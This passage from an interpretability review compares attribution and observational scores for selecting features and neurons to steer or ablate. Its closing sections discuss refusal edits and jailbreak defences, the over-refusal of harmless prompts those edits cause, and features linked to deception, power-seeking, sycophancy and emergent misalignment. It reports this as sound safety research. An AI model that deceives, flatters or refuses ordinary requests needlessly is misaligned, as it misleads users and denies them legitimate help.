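The omitted-variable term arises because other things change along with a feature in natural text, whereas steering changes only the feature. It can also arise when the probe reads different positions in the prompt from those the edit changes. If a probe reads a feature only at the last token, and the feature never fires there, the probe predicts that ablating the feature will do nothing, no matter how much the feature contributes at earlier tokens.

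Steering makes the same edit on every input, so its covariance term is zero. Ablation makes large edits on inputs where the feature is strongly active, and the output may be unusually sensitive on those inputs. In the third example, the average edit is −1 and the average gradient is 0.5, so their product is −0.5. But the whole edit falls on the input where the gradient is 1, so the average of the products is −1.

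In that last example, the exact effect of the ablation is −0.5, so the probe's estimate is correct and the attribution is twice the true size. Attribution extends the slope at 2 all the way down to 0, whereas the probe's line joins the two points the ablation moves between. A probe that disagrees with the attribution may therefore still be right about the intervention, and comparing it with measured effects shows whether it is.

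### Probe coefficients and steering

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, arithmetic and the indirect-object task described earlier. They chose features with FDFI, an observational importance score that accounts for correlations between features. This gave 756 feature-task pairs with enough data to analyse. They compared each feature's attribution with its probe coefficient, the slope of a probe that reads the feature's direction at the last token.

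The median attribution was 4.6 per cent of the probe coefficient in GPT-2, 3.2 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, 2.8 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 3.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Sampling noise contributed to this gap, because a slope estimated from a few prompts can easily be too large in either direction. In simulations where the true coefficient equalled the attribution, noise alone brought the typical median ratio down to between 7 and 23 per cent. None of the 20,000 simulations for each model gave a ratio as low as the real one, so noise can't explain the whole gap. Tests on individual combinations found a significant difference in only 227 of the 756, so the typical gap is much better established than the gap for any particular feature.

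The researchers also steered with the features that had the largest probe coefficients. The typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the measured effect per unit of steering, whereas the attribution matched that effect almost exactly. The steering steps were small, typically changing the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent. The close match is therefore expected, because the attribution is a slope, and a correctly calculated slope has to be accurate over such small steps.

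Attribution is less accurate for steps of a practical size. When each FDFI feature was moved by its maximum activation, attribution had the right sign for 95 to 98 per cent of features, but its error exceeded half the size of the effect for 4 to 24 per cent. At five times that distance, the error exceeded half the effect for 65 to 74 per cent. Attribution also became worse at identifying the feature with the largest steering response per unit. Across 28 combinations of model and task, it picked the right feature in all 28 for small steps, in 16 at the maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum. A random choice would be right in about three.

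### Predicting the effects of ablation

In the next experiment, Guo and colleagues ablated one feature at a time on new prompts. They compared each measured effect with two predictions, one from the gradient on that prompt and one from a probe. The prediction errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
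|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe appears to do worse than random guessing at predicting signs because the scoring counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the last token, and it predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive there.

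A further analysis used probes that read an average over all positions in the prompt, which reduced the zero predictions to at most 2 per cent of features in each model. The new probes agreed in sign with the attribution roughly 46 to 66 per cent of the time in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, and about 84 per cent in Llama. Their predictions were typically 3 to 18 times the size of the attribution. These fairer probes therefore do much better than the table suggests, but in GPT-2 and the Gemma models they still predict the sign little better than chance.

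The test also favours the gradient in two ways. The gradient's prediction comes from attribution patching, which was designed to estimate the effect that the experiment measures, and it uses the gradient on the same prompt, while the probe has to generalise from other prompts. Even so, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was only about 0.6 in the Gemma models, compared with at least 0.94 in the other two. The gradient therefore predicted the direction of an ablation's effect more reliably than its size.

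In one example, the observational score FDFI selected some features that lowered the probability of the right answer. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the first-ranked of the 39 features FDFI selected for this task raised that probability to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. However, the researchers chose the example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to outperform FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. On two similar prompts, ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 and 0.007.

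### Choosing a set of features to ablate

A fairer comparison of rankings used each score to choose a set of up to ten features per task, then ablated each set as a whole on prompts not used in the selection. The table shows how much larger the average effect was for the set chosen by attribution, again in standard deviations.

| Compared with | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attribution ahead |
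|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.40 | 0.37 | 2.03 | 0.19 | 28 of 28 |
| Mann–Whitney test | 0.42 | 0.28 | 2.04 | 0.28 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference of means | 0.33 | −0.005 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.45 | 0.51 | 2.14 | 0.31 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.29 | −0.21 | 1.38 | 0.21 | 23 of 28 |

Attribution clearly beat correlation, the Mann–Whitney test and the probe coefficient. Its lead over FDFI is less certain, because FDFI did better on Gemma-2-2B and the 95 per cent interval for attribution's average lead, from −0.18 to 1.44, includes zero. An observational score can therefore come close to attribution, but the recorded data do not guarantee that it will.

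Attribution also had an advantage by design, because the researchers chose its sets to have the largest estimated ablation effect. Of the simple observational scores, the difference of means did best. It had also done well in Antverg and Belinkov's steering tests, but in NeuronEval it was worse than correlation at finding the right label for a unit. So the best score for naming a feature may be a poor choice for deciding which features to change.

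### Input scores and output scores

In these experiments the desired output was a known answer. Researchers who steer a model towards a topic have no single right answer whose gradient they can take, so they need another way to measure effects. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed one score for what activates a feature and another for what the feature does to the output.

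Both scores start from a list $\ell$ of 20 tokens that the feature should promote. The list comes from the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final conversion from activations to token scores directly to the feature's decoder direction. The input score uses the set $T$ of tokens that activate the feature most strongly in ordinary text:

$$S_{in} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } T \text{ that are also in } \ell}{\text{number of tokens in } T}$$

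For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then found the highest-ranked token from $\ell$ in the model's predictions. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary contains $N$ tokens, the score is

$$S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{normal}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)p$$

A high output score therefore means that amplifying the feature makes at least one of its expected tokens likely.

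Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write fluently about hair.

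The input score is narrower than the observational scores discussed so far because it measures only whether the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens it should promote. A feature that reliably detects one concept and promotes another can therefore score zero. The results show that features that activate on a word rarely make the model produce it, but late features may still respond to recognisable inputs.

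Filtering features by output score improved steering. The researchers counted how many tokens from the list $\ell$ appeared in each steered text of up to 20 tokens. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 for all features to 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9, whereas random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. The filter also helped when applied only to late-layer features, so it did more than select later layers. Some of the improvement came from the design of the test, because the output score and the test both depend on $\ell$.

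AxBench provides a more independent test, in which a language model grades steered text for the intended concept, fluency and instruction following. Using only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score in Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). The paper's "nearly threefold" figure compares the filtered features with AxBench's published results, which were lower than the paper's own unfiltered results.

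The filtered features did about as well as the best rival methods that alter activations, but asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers. AxBench pairs each concept with a particular feature, so filtering out features probably also removes the concepts that are hardest to steer. If so, the filtered average isn't strictly comparable with averages over all the concepts.

Features that pass such a filter can still need very different steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) selected features that fired more often on harmful requests than on neutral text, then discarded those that barely changed the model's output. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, steering 88 of the remaining 100 features could raise the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, but the strength required varied fivefold. Features whose decoder directions had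 close neighbours tended to need less steering. This relationship helped to rank the features but predicted almost none of the variation in the strength they needed.

### Comparing observational scores for steering

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four scores on three tasks: using information from the prompt that conflicts with what the model has learned, changing the sentiment of a text, and making a text less toxic. If observational scores reliably found the best features for steering, we would expect the same score to do best across tasks and models. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

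| Score | Llama-2-7B: conflict | Llama-2-7B: sentiment | Llama-2-7B: toxicity | Gemma-2-2B: conflict | Gemma-2-2B: sentiment | Gemma-2-2B: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference of means | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Difference in firing frequency | 68.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| Both differences | 70.0 | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
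| Mutual information | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

Every score selected features that improved on the unsteered model, so observational selection is useful. But mutual information was the best of the four scores for sentiment in Llama and the worst in Gemma. On the conflict task, the differences between scores were small compared with the variation between runs. Agreement between the scores would not have shown that the features were responsible for the behavior either, since three observational scores had selected the same "reasoning features", which mostly responded to particular words.

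Liu and colleagues also tested the order within each list. They kept the top 50 features, replaced the next 50 with a random draw from ranks 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100, so the original was not the best possible set. But this is weak evidence against the ranking, because the best of 32 random draws will often beat a reasonable choice by chance.

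The proposed improvement adds features whose decoder directions are similar to those of high-ranked features. An autoencoder can split one concept across several features, some of which then get low scores. Adding them raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of score, task and model. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, and several were too small to distinguish from chance. The consistency suggests that ranking features one at a time leaves out some that would help.

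### Feature rankings in robot policies

In a study of robots, the choice of observational score made a large difference to the measured effect. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained autoencoders on two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They used the path of the robot's hand to identify recurring events, such as grasping or releasing an object, and ranked the autoencoders' features in three ways. One ranking favoured features whose activation jumped or spiked at these events. The other two used average activation, one near the events and the other throughout the task.

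The researchers zeroed the top features one at a time in simulated tasks. OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68.0 per cent of attempts. Zeroing a feature from the event-based list in the model's last layer lowered success by an average of 19.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 and 4.5 points for features from the two activation-based lists. Zeroing random active features made almost no difference. The event-based list shared only about 5 per cent of its features with each of the other two. All three rankings came from recorded activations, so a well-chosen observational score can find features that affect task success.

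The same ranking had no such advantage in the second model, π0.5. In the part that processes images and language, zeroing features had little effect whichever ranking selected them. In the part that produces movements, zeroing one feature from any of the three lists cut success from 96.4 per cent to between 0 and 15 per cent, while zeroing random features lowered it by 1 to 23 percentage points. Two of the lists consist of the most active features, so zeroing them may remove a large constant contribution, as it did for unit D. Jin and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that this part is sensitive to many changes, rather than as evidence that the features control particular events. Even in OpenVLA, zeroing features selected for one set of events did about as much damage on other tasks.

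Success rates also missed some effects. Amplifying one top-ranked feature in π0.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher while still completing the task. A randomly chosen feature produced a lift of 6.1 centimetres on a similar task, so a low-ranked feature could still influence movement.

### Correlation as a cheap first filter

One defence of observational scores is that they only need to produce a shortlist. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) uses correlation to find candidate features and an intervention to test them. It records feature activations while the model writes its answers, and correlates each feature with whether the answer is correct or otherwise desirable. It then takes the most positively correlated feature in each layer and steers with it at its average activation on successful answers. The full version, CorrSteer-P, tests these features on separate data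 and keeps those that improve performance, while a simpler version, CorrSteer-A, skips this test.

The table shows success rates in Gemma-2-2B on general knowledge (MMLU), social bias in ambiguous questions (BBQ), refusal of harmful requests (HarmBench) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The researchers adapted two rival methods. One selects features by mutual information, and the other by Fisher information, a score based on gradients.

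| Method | MMLU | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2 | 59.5 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| Correlation, no intervention test (CorrSteer-A) | 55.5 | 62.1 | 73.8 | 40.3 |
| Correlation, then intervention test (CorrSteer-P) | 54.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| Mutual information | 55.0 | 64.8 | 65.4 | not given |
| Fisher information | 52.8 | 61.8 | 45.9 | not given |

The paper's main gains, 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench, come from the version without the intervention test. They are evidence that correlation can find useful features, but they don't show that the intervention test adds anything. Correlation did little better than mutual information on MMLU, and results on HarmBench varied too much between runs to distinguish the leading methods.

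The second stage helped on BBQ, where it kept 7 of 25 features and raised success from 62.1 to 66.0 per cent. On GSM8K it avoided most of the damage that the untested features caused, although neither version beat the unsteered model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that passed ranged from 27 of 31 for HarmBench to 5 of 31 for the harder knowledge test MMLU-Pro. A high correlation with success was therefore a more reliable sign on some tasks than on others, and the intervention was needed to find out which.

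Negative correlations also failed to predict the effects of intervention. Subtracting features that accompany wrong answers should improve performance if correlation reflects effect, but accuracy barely changed when Cho and colleagues subtracted one such feature. When they subtracted one in every layer, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 14.0 to 0.7 per cent. They suggest that these features are often inactive on correct answers, in which case subtracting them adds a disturbance instead of removing a cause of error.

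As a control, the researchers steered with random features, and accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.3 per cent. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the random features probably stopped the model from answering in the required form. The control shows that selecting features by correlation avoids very harmful ones, but it provides little evidence of how close the selected features come to the best ones.

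Cho and colleagues also argue that correlation suits SAE features because an autoencoder combines them linearly. That combination reconstructs the activations of one layer, but the later layers that turn those activations into an answer are nonlinear. The curvature term in Guo and colleagues' decomposition measures the error this can cause.

The stronger argument for correlation is that it takes little compute. The whole procedure took about nine minutes for 4,000 examples on one graphics processor and needed no gradients. It also works when the outcome is a grade for a long answer, which has no simple gradient. When the desired output is a known answer, correlation saves less compute, because attribution needs only one backward pass per prompt to score every feature. Guo and colleagues also consider observational scores useful for finding candidates, as long as claims about an intervention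 rest on evidence about that intervention.

The length of the shortlist matters too, because the intervention tests only the features on it and can't recover a good one that the first stage left out. CorrSteer takes one feature per layer. If FDFI had supplied a shortlist of that length for the prompt about Turkey, the 23rd-ranked feature would not have reached the second stage.

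## What the disagreement means for safety claims

Claims about which components make a model refuse harmful requests, invent facts or deceive people also usually start from a ranking. The choice of score matters more here because a developer may edit or monitor a model based on the result.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested how much the choice of score matters for refusal. They treated each row of a weight matrix as a component. A transformer's layers multiply activations by these matrices, and each row produces one number of the output. Setting a row to zero fixes that number at zero, and the edited model is run without retraining.

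### Stable rankings can be wrong

Before turning to refusal, Eswar and colleagues tested whether seven scores could identify rows that a model can do without. Two are attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides the credit for it among components, one layer at a time. Integrated gradients (IG) is the averaging method described earlier, here with 16 points and a baseline of zero. A third score averages each row's ranks under LRP and IG. The other four are the average size of a row's weights, its mean activation (ignoring sign), random numbers, and Wanda, which multiplies weights by the typical size of their inputs.

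The researchers used five base models, which have had no chat training. They zeroed the 30 per cent of rows that each score ranked lowest and measured perplexity, then did the same with the highest 30 per cent. They also measured how stable each ranking was by comparing the version computed from 8 text samples with the one from 128. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact.

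| Score | Stability (Spearman) | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| LRP and IG averaged | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |

A model that gave every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Zeroing the rows ranked least important by mean activation therefore left a model worse than uniform guessing. Beyond that level, differences in perplexity mean little, so the last column doesn't show which score best identifies important rows. Zeroing 30 per cent of the rows did serious damage even when they were chosen by attribution methods. At 10 per cent, accuracy on eight standard tests was about 0.58 with IG and the averaged ranking, compared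 with 0.67 for the intact model.

Mean activation is stable because some rows produce large numbers on almost any text. Ranking rows by their order in the model file would also be perfectly stable, but would contain no information about importance. Stability measures sampling noise, which was also low in Huang's two ablation rankings of GPT-2's heads, even though the rankings had none of their top five heads in common. Instability doesn't make a score better either, although the two most stable scores did worst here.

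Agreement between scores did not make removal safe either. The lists of the 30 per cent of rows that Wanda and mean activation each ranked lowest had a Jaccard overlap of 0.91 in attention layers and 0.70 in feed-forward layers, compared with 0.18 for two random lists of that length. Removing the rows on either list ruined the model. The averaged attribution ranking shared almost no rows with mean activation (an overlap below 0.01), so the two kinds of score led to nearly opposite choices of what to remove.

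Agreement between the two attribution methods looked more useful. Zeroing only the rows in the lowest 30 per cent under both LRP and IG raised perplexity from 10.6 to just 10.7. However, this removes fewer rows than using either method alone, which explains some of the improvement.

### Adding refusal to chat models

Eswar and colleagues then used the same intervention to add refusal to four chat models, three from the Llama 3 family and Qwen3-8B. They took pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in five areas: hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with its scores for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They used LRP or IG to estimate how strongly each row pushed towards compliance. To find the rows that mattered mainly for harmful requests, they subtracted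 each row's result for harmless prompts from its result for harmful ones. A penalty protected rows that the model needs for ordinary text.

The researchers tried up to 36 settings for most combinations of method, model and area. They reported the setting that produced the most refusals while refusing at most 10 per cent of the matched harmless prompts and keeping perplexity at or below 100. They appear to have chosen this setting using the same 500 test prompts on which they report results, which would inflate the results slightly. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B after the edits for hate prompts. Its third column uses OR-Bench-Hard, a separate collection of prompts that look harmful but are not.

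| Rows chosen by | Hate prompts refused | Harmless but suspicious prompts refused | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| IG | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| LRP and IG averaged | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Mean activation | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

For crime prompts, refusal reached 0.91 with LRP, 0.84 with IG and 0.95 with the averaged ranking, compared with 0.30 for random rows and 0.08 for mean activation. The choice of scoring statistic therefore determined whether the same kind of edit raised or lowered refusal.

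The comparison put mean activation at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers gave the attribution methods the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts but ranked rows by mean activation without it. A row's average activation can be large whether or not the row responds specifically to harmful requests. The difference of means would have been a fairer observational score to compare, and it did better than most other observational scores when Guo and colleagues used it to choose features for ablation. The experiment shows that mean activation is a bad guide to refusal, but it doesn't show how a contrastive observational score would do.

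After the LRP edit, Llama refused 82 per cent of hate prompts and 78 per cent of harmless but suspicious prompts, but only 0.4 per cent of the harmless prompts matched to the hate prompts. The edit therefore looks selective when tested on the matched prompts and unselective when tested on the suspicious ones, just as two sets of negative examples could pick out different politician neurons. In Qwen3-8B, the LRP edits for crime and adult content raised refusal of harmless but suspicious prompts from 60 to 100 per cent.

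Across the hate and crime edits on Llama-3.1-8B, the attribution methods also lowered arithmetic accuracy by 22 to 34 percentage points. Perplexity hardly changed, so it did not reflect this damage. For medical and legal prompts, most of the edits needed 7.5 to 10 per cent of the rows, and arithmetic accuracy fell to or near zero.

Because the ranking and the automatic judge both respond to typical refusal phrases, an edited model might only have learned to open its answers like refusals. Eswar and colleagues argue against this with results from SorryBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, where attribution edits for hate and crime produced refusal rates of 0.76 to 0.98. But editing random rows produced rates of 0.78 for hate and 0.84 for crime. The crime rate is higher than IG's 0.76 and close to LRP's 0.86, so the SorryBench results are weak evidence that the attribution methods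 choose better rows than random selection does.

### What the layer-matched control adds

An attribution method might succeed only because it picks the right layers, in which case any other rows in those layers would work as well. To test this, Eswar and colleagues made three random versions of each LRP edit of Llama-3.1-8B, each zeroing as many rows in each layer as the original edit did. They rescored the original edits in the same run, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

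| Area | Share of rows zeroed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.56 | 0.005 |

This is good evidence that the choice of rows within a layer matters. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the unedited model refused 49 per cent of hate prompts and the random rows lowered that by about 21 points, a large part of the 54-point gap.

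The medical and legal gaps are the largest but probably the least informative. Zeroing a random 10 per cent of rows in a smaller base model, Llama-3.2-1B, raised perplexity from 16.5 to more than 11,000. A model that damaged can't write a coherent refusal, so the control would have failed whatever rows LRP had chosen. The LRP edits avoided such damage partly because they used a penalty to protect rows needed for ordinary text, while the random edits did not. A stricter control would zero random rows that are no more important to ordinary text than the ones LRP chose.

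### Different rows, similar refusals

LRP and IG both added refusal, but they ranked different rows highest. Across the four chat models and five areas, their top 1 per cent lists had a Jaccard overlap of 3 to 6 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for two random lists. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard overlap of 3 to 6 per cent means that about 6 to 11 per cent of each list is also on the other, not 3 to 6 rows in every 100, as Eswar and colleagues interpret it.

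The better method also changed with the model. In the two smaller Llamas, IG produced more refusals than LRP in nine of the ten combinations of area and model. In the two larger models, each method produced more in five of the ten. For hate prompts, IG led by 0.92 to 0.75 in Llama-3.2-1B, while LRP led by 0.96 to 0.91 in Qwen3-8B. A researcher who had validated IG on the small Llamas would have had little basis for preferring it in Qwen.

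Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusal. That is plausible, but the row counts may exaggerate how different the sets are. In these models, a feed-forward neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each computed by its own weight row, so zeroing either row sets the activation to zero. If LRP picks one row of the pair and IG picks the other, the lists share no rows, but the edits have the same effect. About 78 per cent of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B are of these two kinds, so counting shared neurons would be a better test of how different the sets are.

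The rows that both methods select might also account for much of the rise in refusal. Yin and Steinhardt dealt with a similar problem by excluding attention heads that ranked highly on both of their scores. A similar test here would zero only the rows unique to one method and check whether refusal still rises.

The experiments show that zeroing a certain set of rows is sufficient to add refusal. They don't show that any set is necessary, which would mean that no edit that left it alone could have the same effect. The success of two mostly different lists is evidence against this. The edits also don't identify what produced the model's refusals before it was changed. Eswar and colleagues state that they did not test necessity, and that research claiming to have found a mechanism needs to test it.

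### Hallucination neurons

A model hallucinates when it produces a plausible answer that is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons are enough to predict when this will happen. They measured each neuron's contribution as a share of its layer's output while the model answered trivia questions. They then trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to separate true answers from false ones, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. This score is observational, and the L1 penalty tends to pick one neuron from a group of near-duplicates.

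As a control, the researchers trained probes on equal numbers of random neurons. Across six models and four question sets, H-Neurons were more accurate in 23 of 24 comparisons. On trivia questions, they reached 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, against 56 to 68 per cent for random neurons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where H-Neurons scored 43.1 per cent and random neurons scored 50.6 per cent.

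Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text and give up a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers conclude that these neurons control a general tendency to comply. However, the experiment only compares different strengths of the same neurons. Without a matching test of other neurons in the same layers, it can't show that H-Neurons are special in this respect.

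*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and a medical version of it. It confirmed that a handful of neurons can detect hallucinations. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUC of 0.81 on trivia and eight gave 0.97 on biomedical questions, though four gave only 0.63 on a set of web questions. The test was easier than real use, because the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always or never got right.

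The probe's choice of neurons was much less stable. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 correlated above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had not selected. Across resamples of the training data, the selected sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.45 to 0.69. At most a quarter of the neurons were still selected when an L2 penalty replaced the L1 penalty. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared on all three.

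Cavus and colleagues' intervention gave a weaker result than their paper suggests. Silencing the nine trivia neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472, and silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 0.482. They describe the effect as significant beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compared the model with its trivia neurons silenced to the intact model. Silencing the trivia neurons lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point more than silencing random ones, or five questions in 500.

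The direction of the effect is also odd, because silencing neurons that cause hallucinations should make answers more accurate. One possible explanation is that the selection also kept neurons with negative weights, which are associated with true answers. Another is that the judge marks a refusal to answer as wrong, so answering "I don't know" more often would not raise the model's score. Under either explanation, the result does not support the idea that switching off "hallucination neurons" makes a model more truthful.

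Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the neurons work across subjects. They trained separate probes for six areas, including general knowledge, law, finance and computer code, in five models. The probes had an average AUC of 0.783 on the area they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Changing only the random seed gave sets of neurons with an average overlap of 0.467, which means more than a third of each set was different if the sets were the same size.

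Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But they label any wrong answer a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment in a financial sentence or a missed bug in a program, which many people wouldn't call hallucinations. Their six tasks also require different forms of answer. Cavus and colleagues found that every probe trained on one of their three sets of factual questions did better than chance on the other two, with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.87. Hallucination probes therefore seem to transfer between similar question-answering tasks, and the results for dissimilar tasks may reflect the labels more than the neurons.

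### Statistically certified safety neurons

A more careful statistical selection doesn't change what kind of claim the score supports. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence based on "statistically certified safety neurons". The researchers recorded activations on 200 harmful prompts, 200 harmless ones and 200 questions from a knowledge test. They selected neurons whose average activation was significantly higher on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones, using a *t*-test with a correction for multiple testing meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5 per cent. They then removed neurons that were also fairly active on the knowledge questions, ranked the rest by AUC and kept the top 1,000 or 2,500.

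The certificate is a statement about association. With enough data, unit A in the four-unit example would easily pass such a test, although the network never uses it. Zhao and colleagues report that activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ significantly for almost every neuron, so the test also excludes little. Some of these neurons may respond to differences in style or subject, because the two sets of prompts come from different collections.

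The evidence for an effect comes from a separate intervention. Zhao and colleagues held the selected neurons at their average activation on harmful prompts, which made the models refuse more. In Llama-3.1-8B, holding 1,000 neurons reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 33.1 to 1.1 per cent. But the model also refused 8.8 per cent of ordinary requests, up from zero, and its general helpfulness score fell from 6.60 to 5.22 out of 10. With 2,500 neurons held, it refused 31.3 per cent of ordinary requests. When the intervention was used only on requests that a detector flagged, the model refused about 3 per cent of ordinary requests and kept nearly all of its helpfulness score.

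The defence works, but the experiments don't show that the certificate is the reason. The researchers compared their neurons with those chosen by probe weights, and the probe's neurons usually did more harm to ordinary answers. But the probe lists contained 3,589 to 17,234 neurons, so they changed much more of the model. In Llama-2, where the two lists were closest in size, 3,589 probe neurons caused fewer needless refusals than 2,503 certified ones (8.8 against 15.0 per cent), although they stopped slightly fewer attacks.

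Zhao and colleagues report no test with random neurons. That control would be particularly useful here because, if nearly every neuron responds differently to harmful and harmless prompts, holding any 2,500 of them at their "harmful" averages might also push the model towards refusing.

### Features in AI developers' reports

AI developers have mostly looked for safety-relevant components among SAE features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features related to deception, power-seeking and flattery in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and changed the model's output by steering with them. They also warned against reading much into the fact that such features exist, since a model can represent lies without lying itself.

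Later reports from OpenAI concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as false health advice, starts to behave badly in other areas too. OpenAI first compared each feature's activation before and after the harmful training, and found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. Its *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked instead at the features whose activation fell most, and found several related to a helpful assistant. In both cases, OpenAI used an observational score to choose candidate features, then used steering to test whether they affected behaviour.

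Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, pointed out that this shortlist could leave out the features that matter most. They replaced the change in activation with an attribution score that estimates how much less likely an answer would become if the activation along the feature's direction were reset to its average over many prompts. They computed this score for a misaligned answer and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, then ranked the features by the difference between the two scores.

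They then steered with the top 100 features from each method and had another model grade the answers. In two case studies, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. They also plotted the typical range of effects from random features to show which effects stood out. The results favour attribution, but the scoring method wasn't the only difference between the lists. The activation score compared two different models, while the attribution score compared good and bad answers from one model, so the lists also came from different data.

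The same feature had the highest attribution in both studies, one on general misalignment and the other on undesirable agreement with users' beliefs. It was also the strongest feature for steering towards either behaviour. The texts that activated it most were political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory writing. Anyone naming the feature from its inputs alone would have missed the effect that made it relevant to safety. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov also found this gap between their input and output scores.

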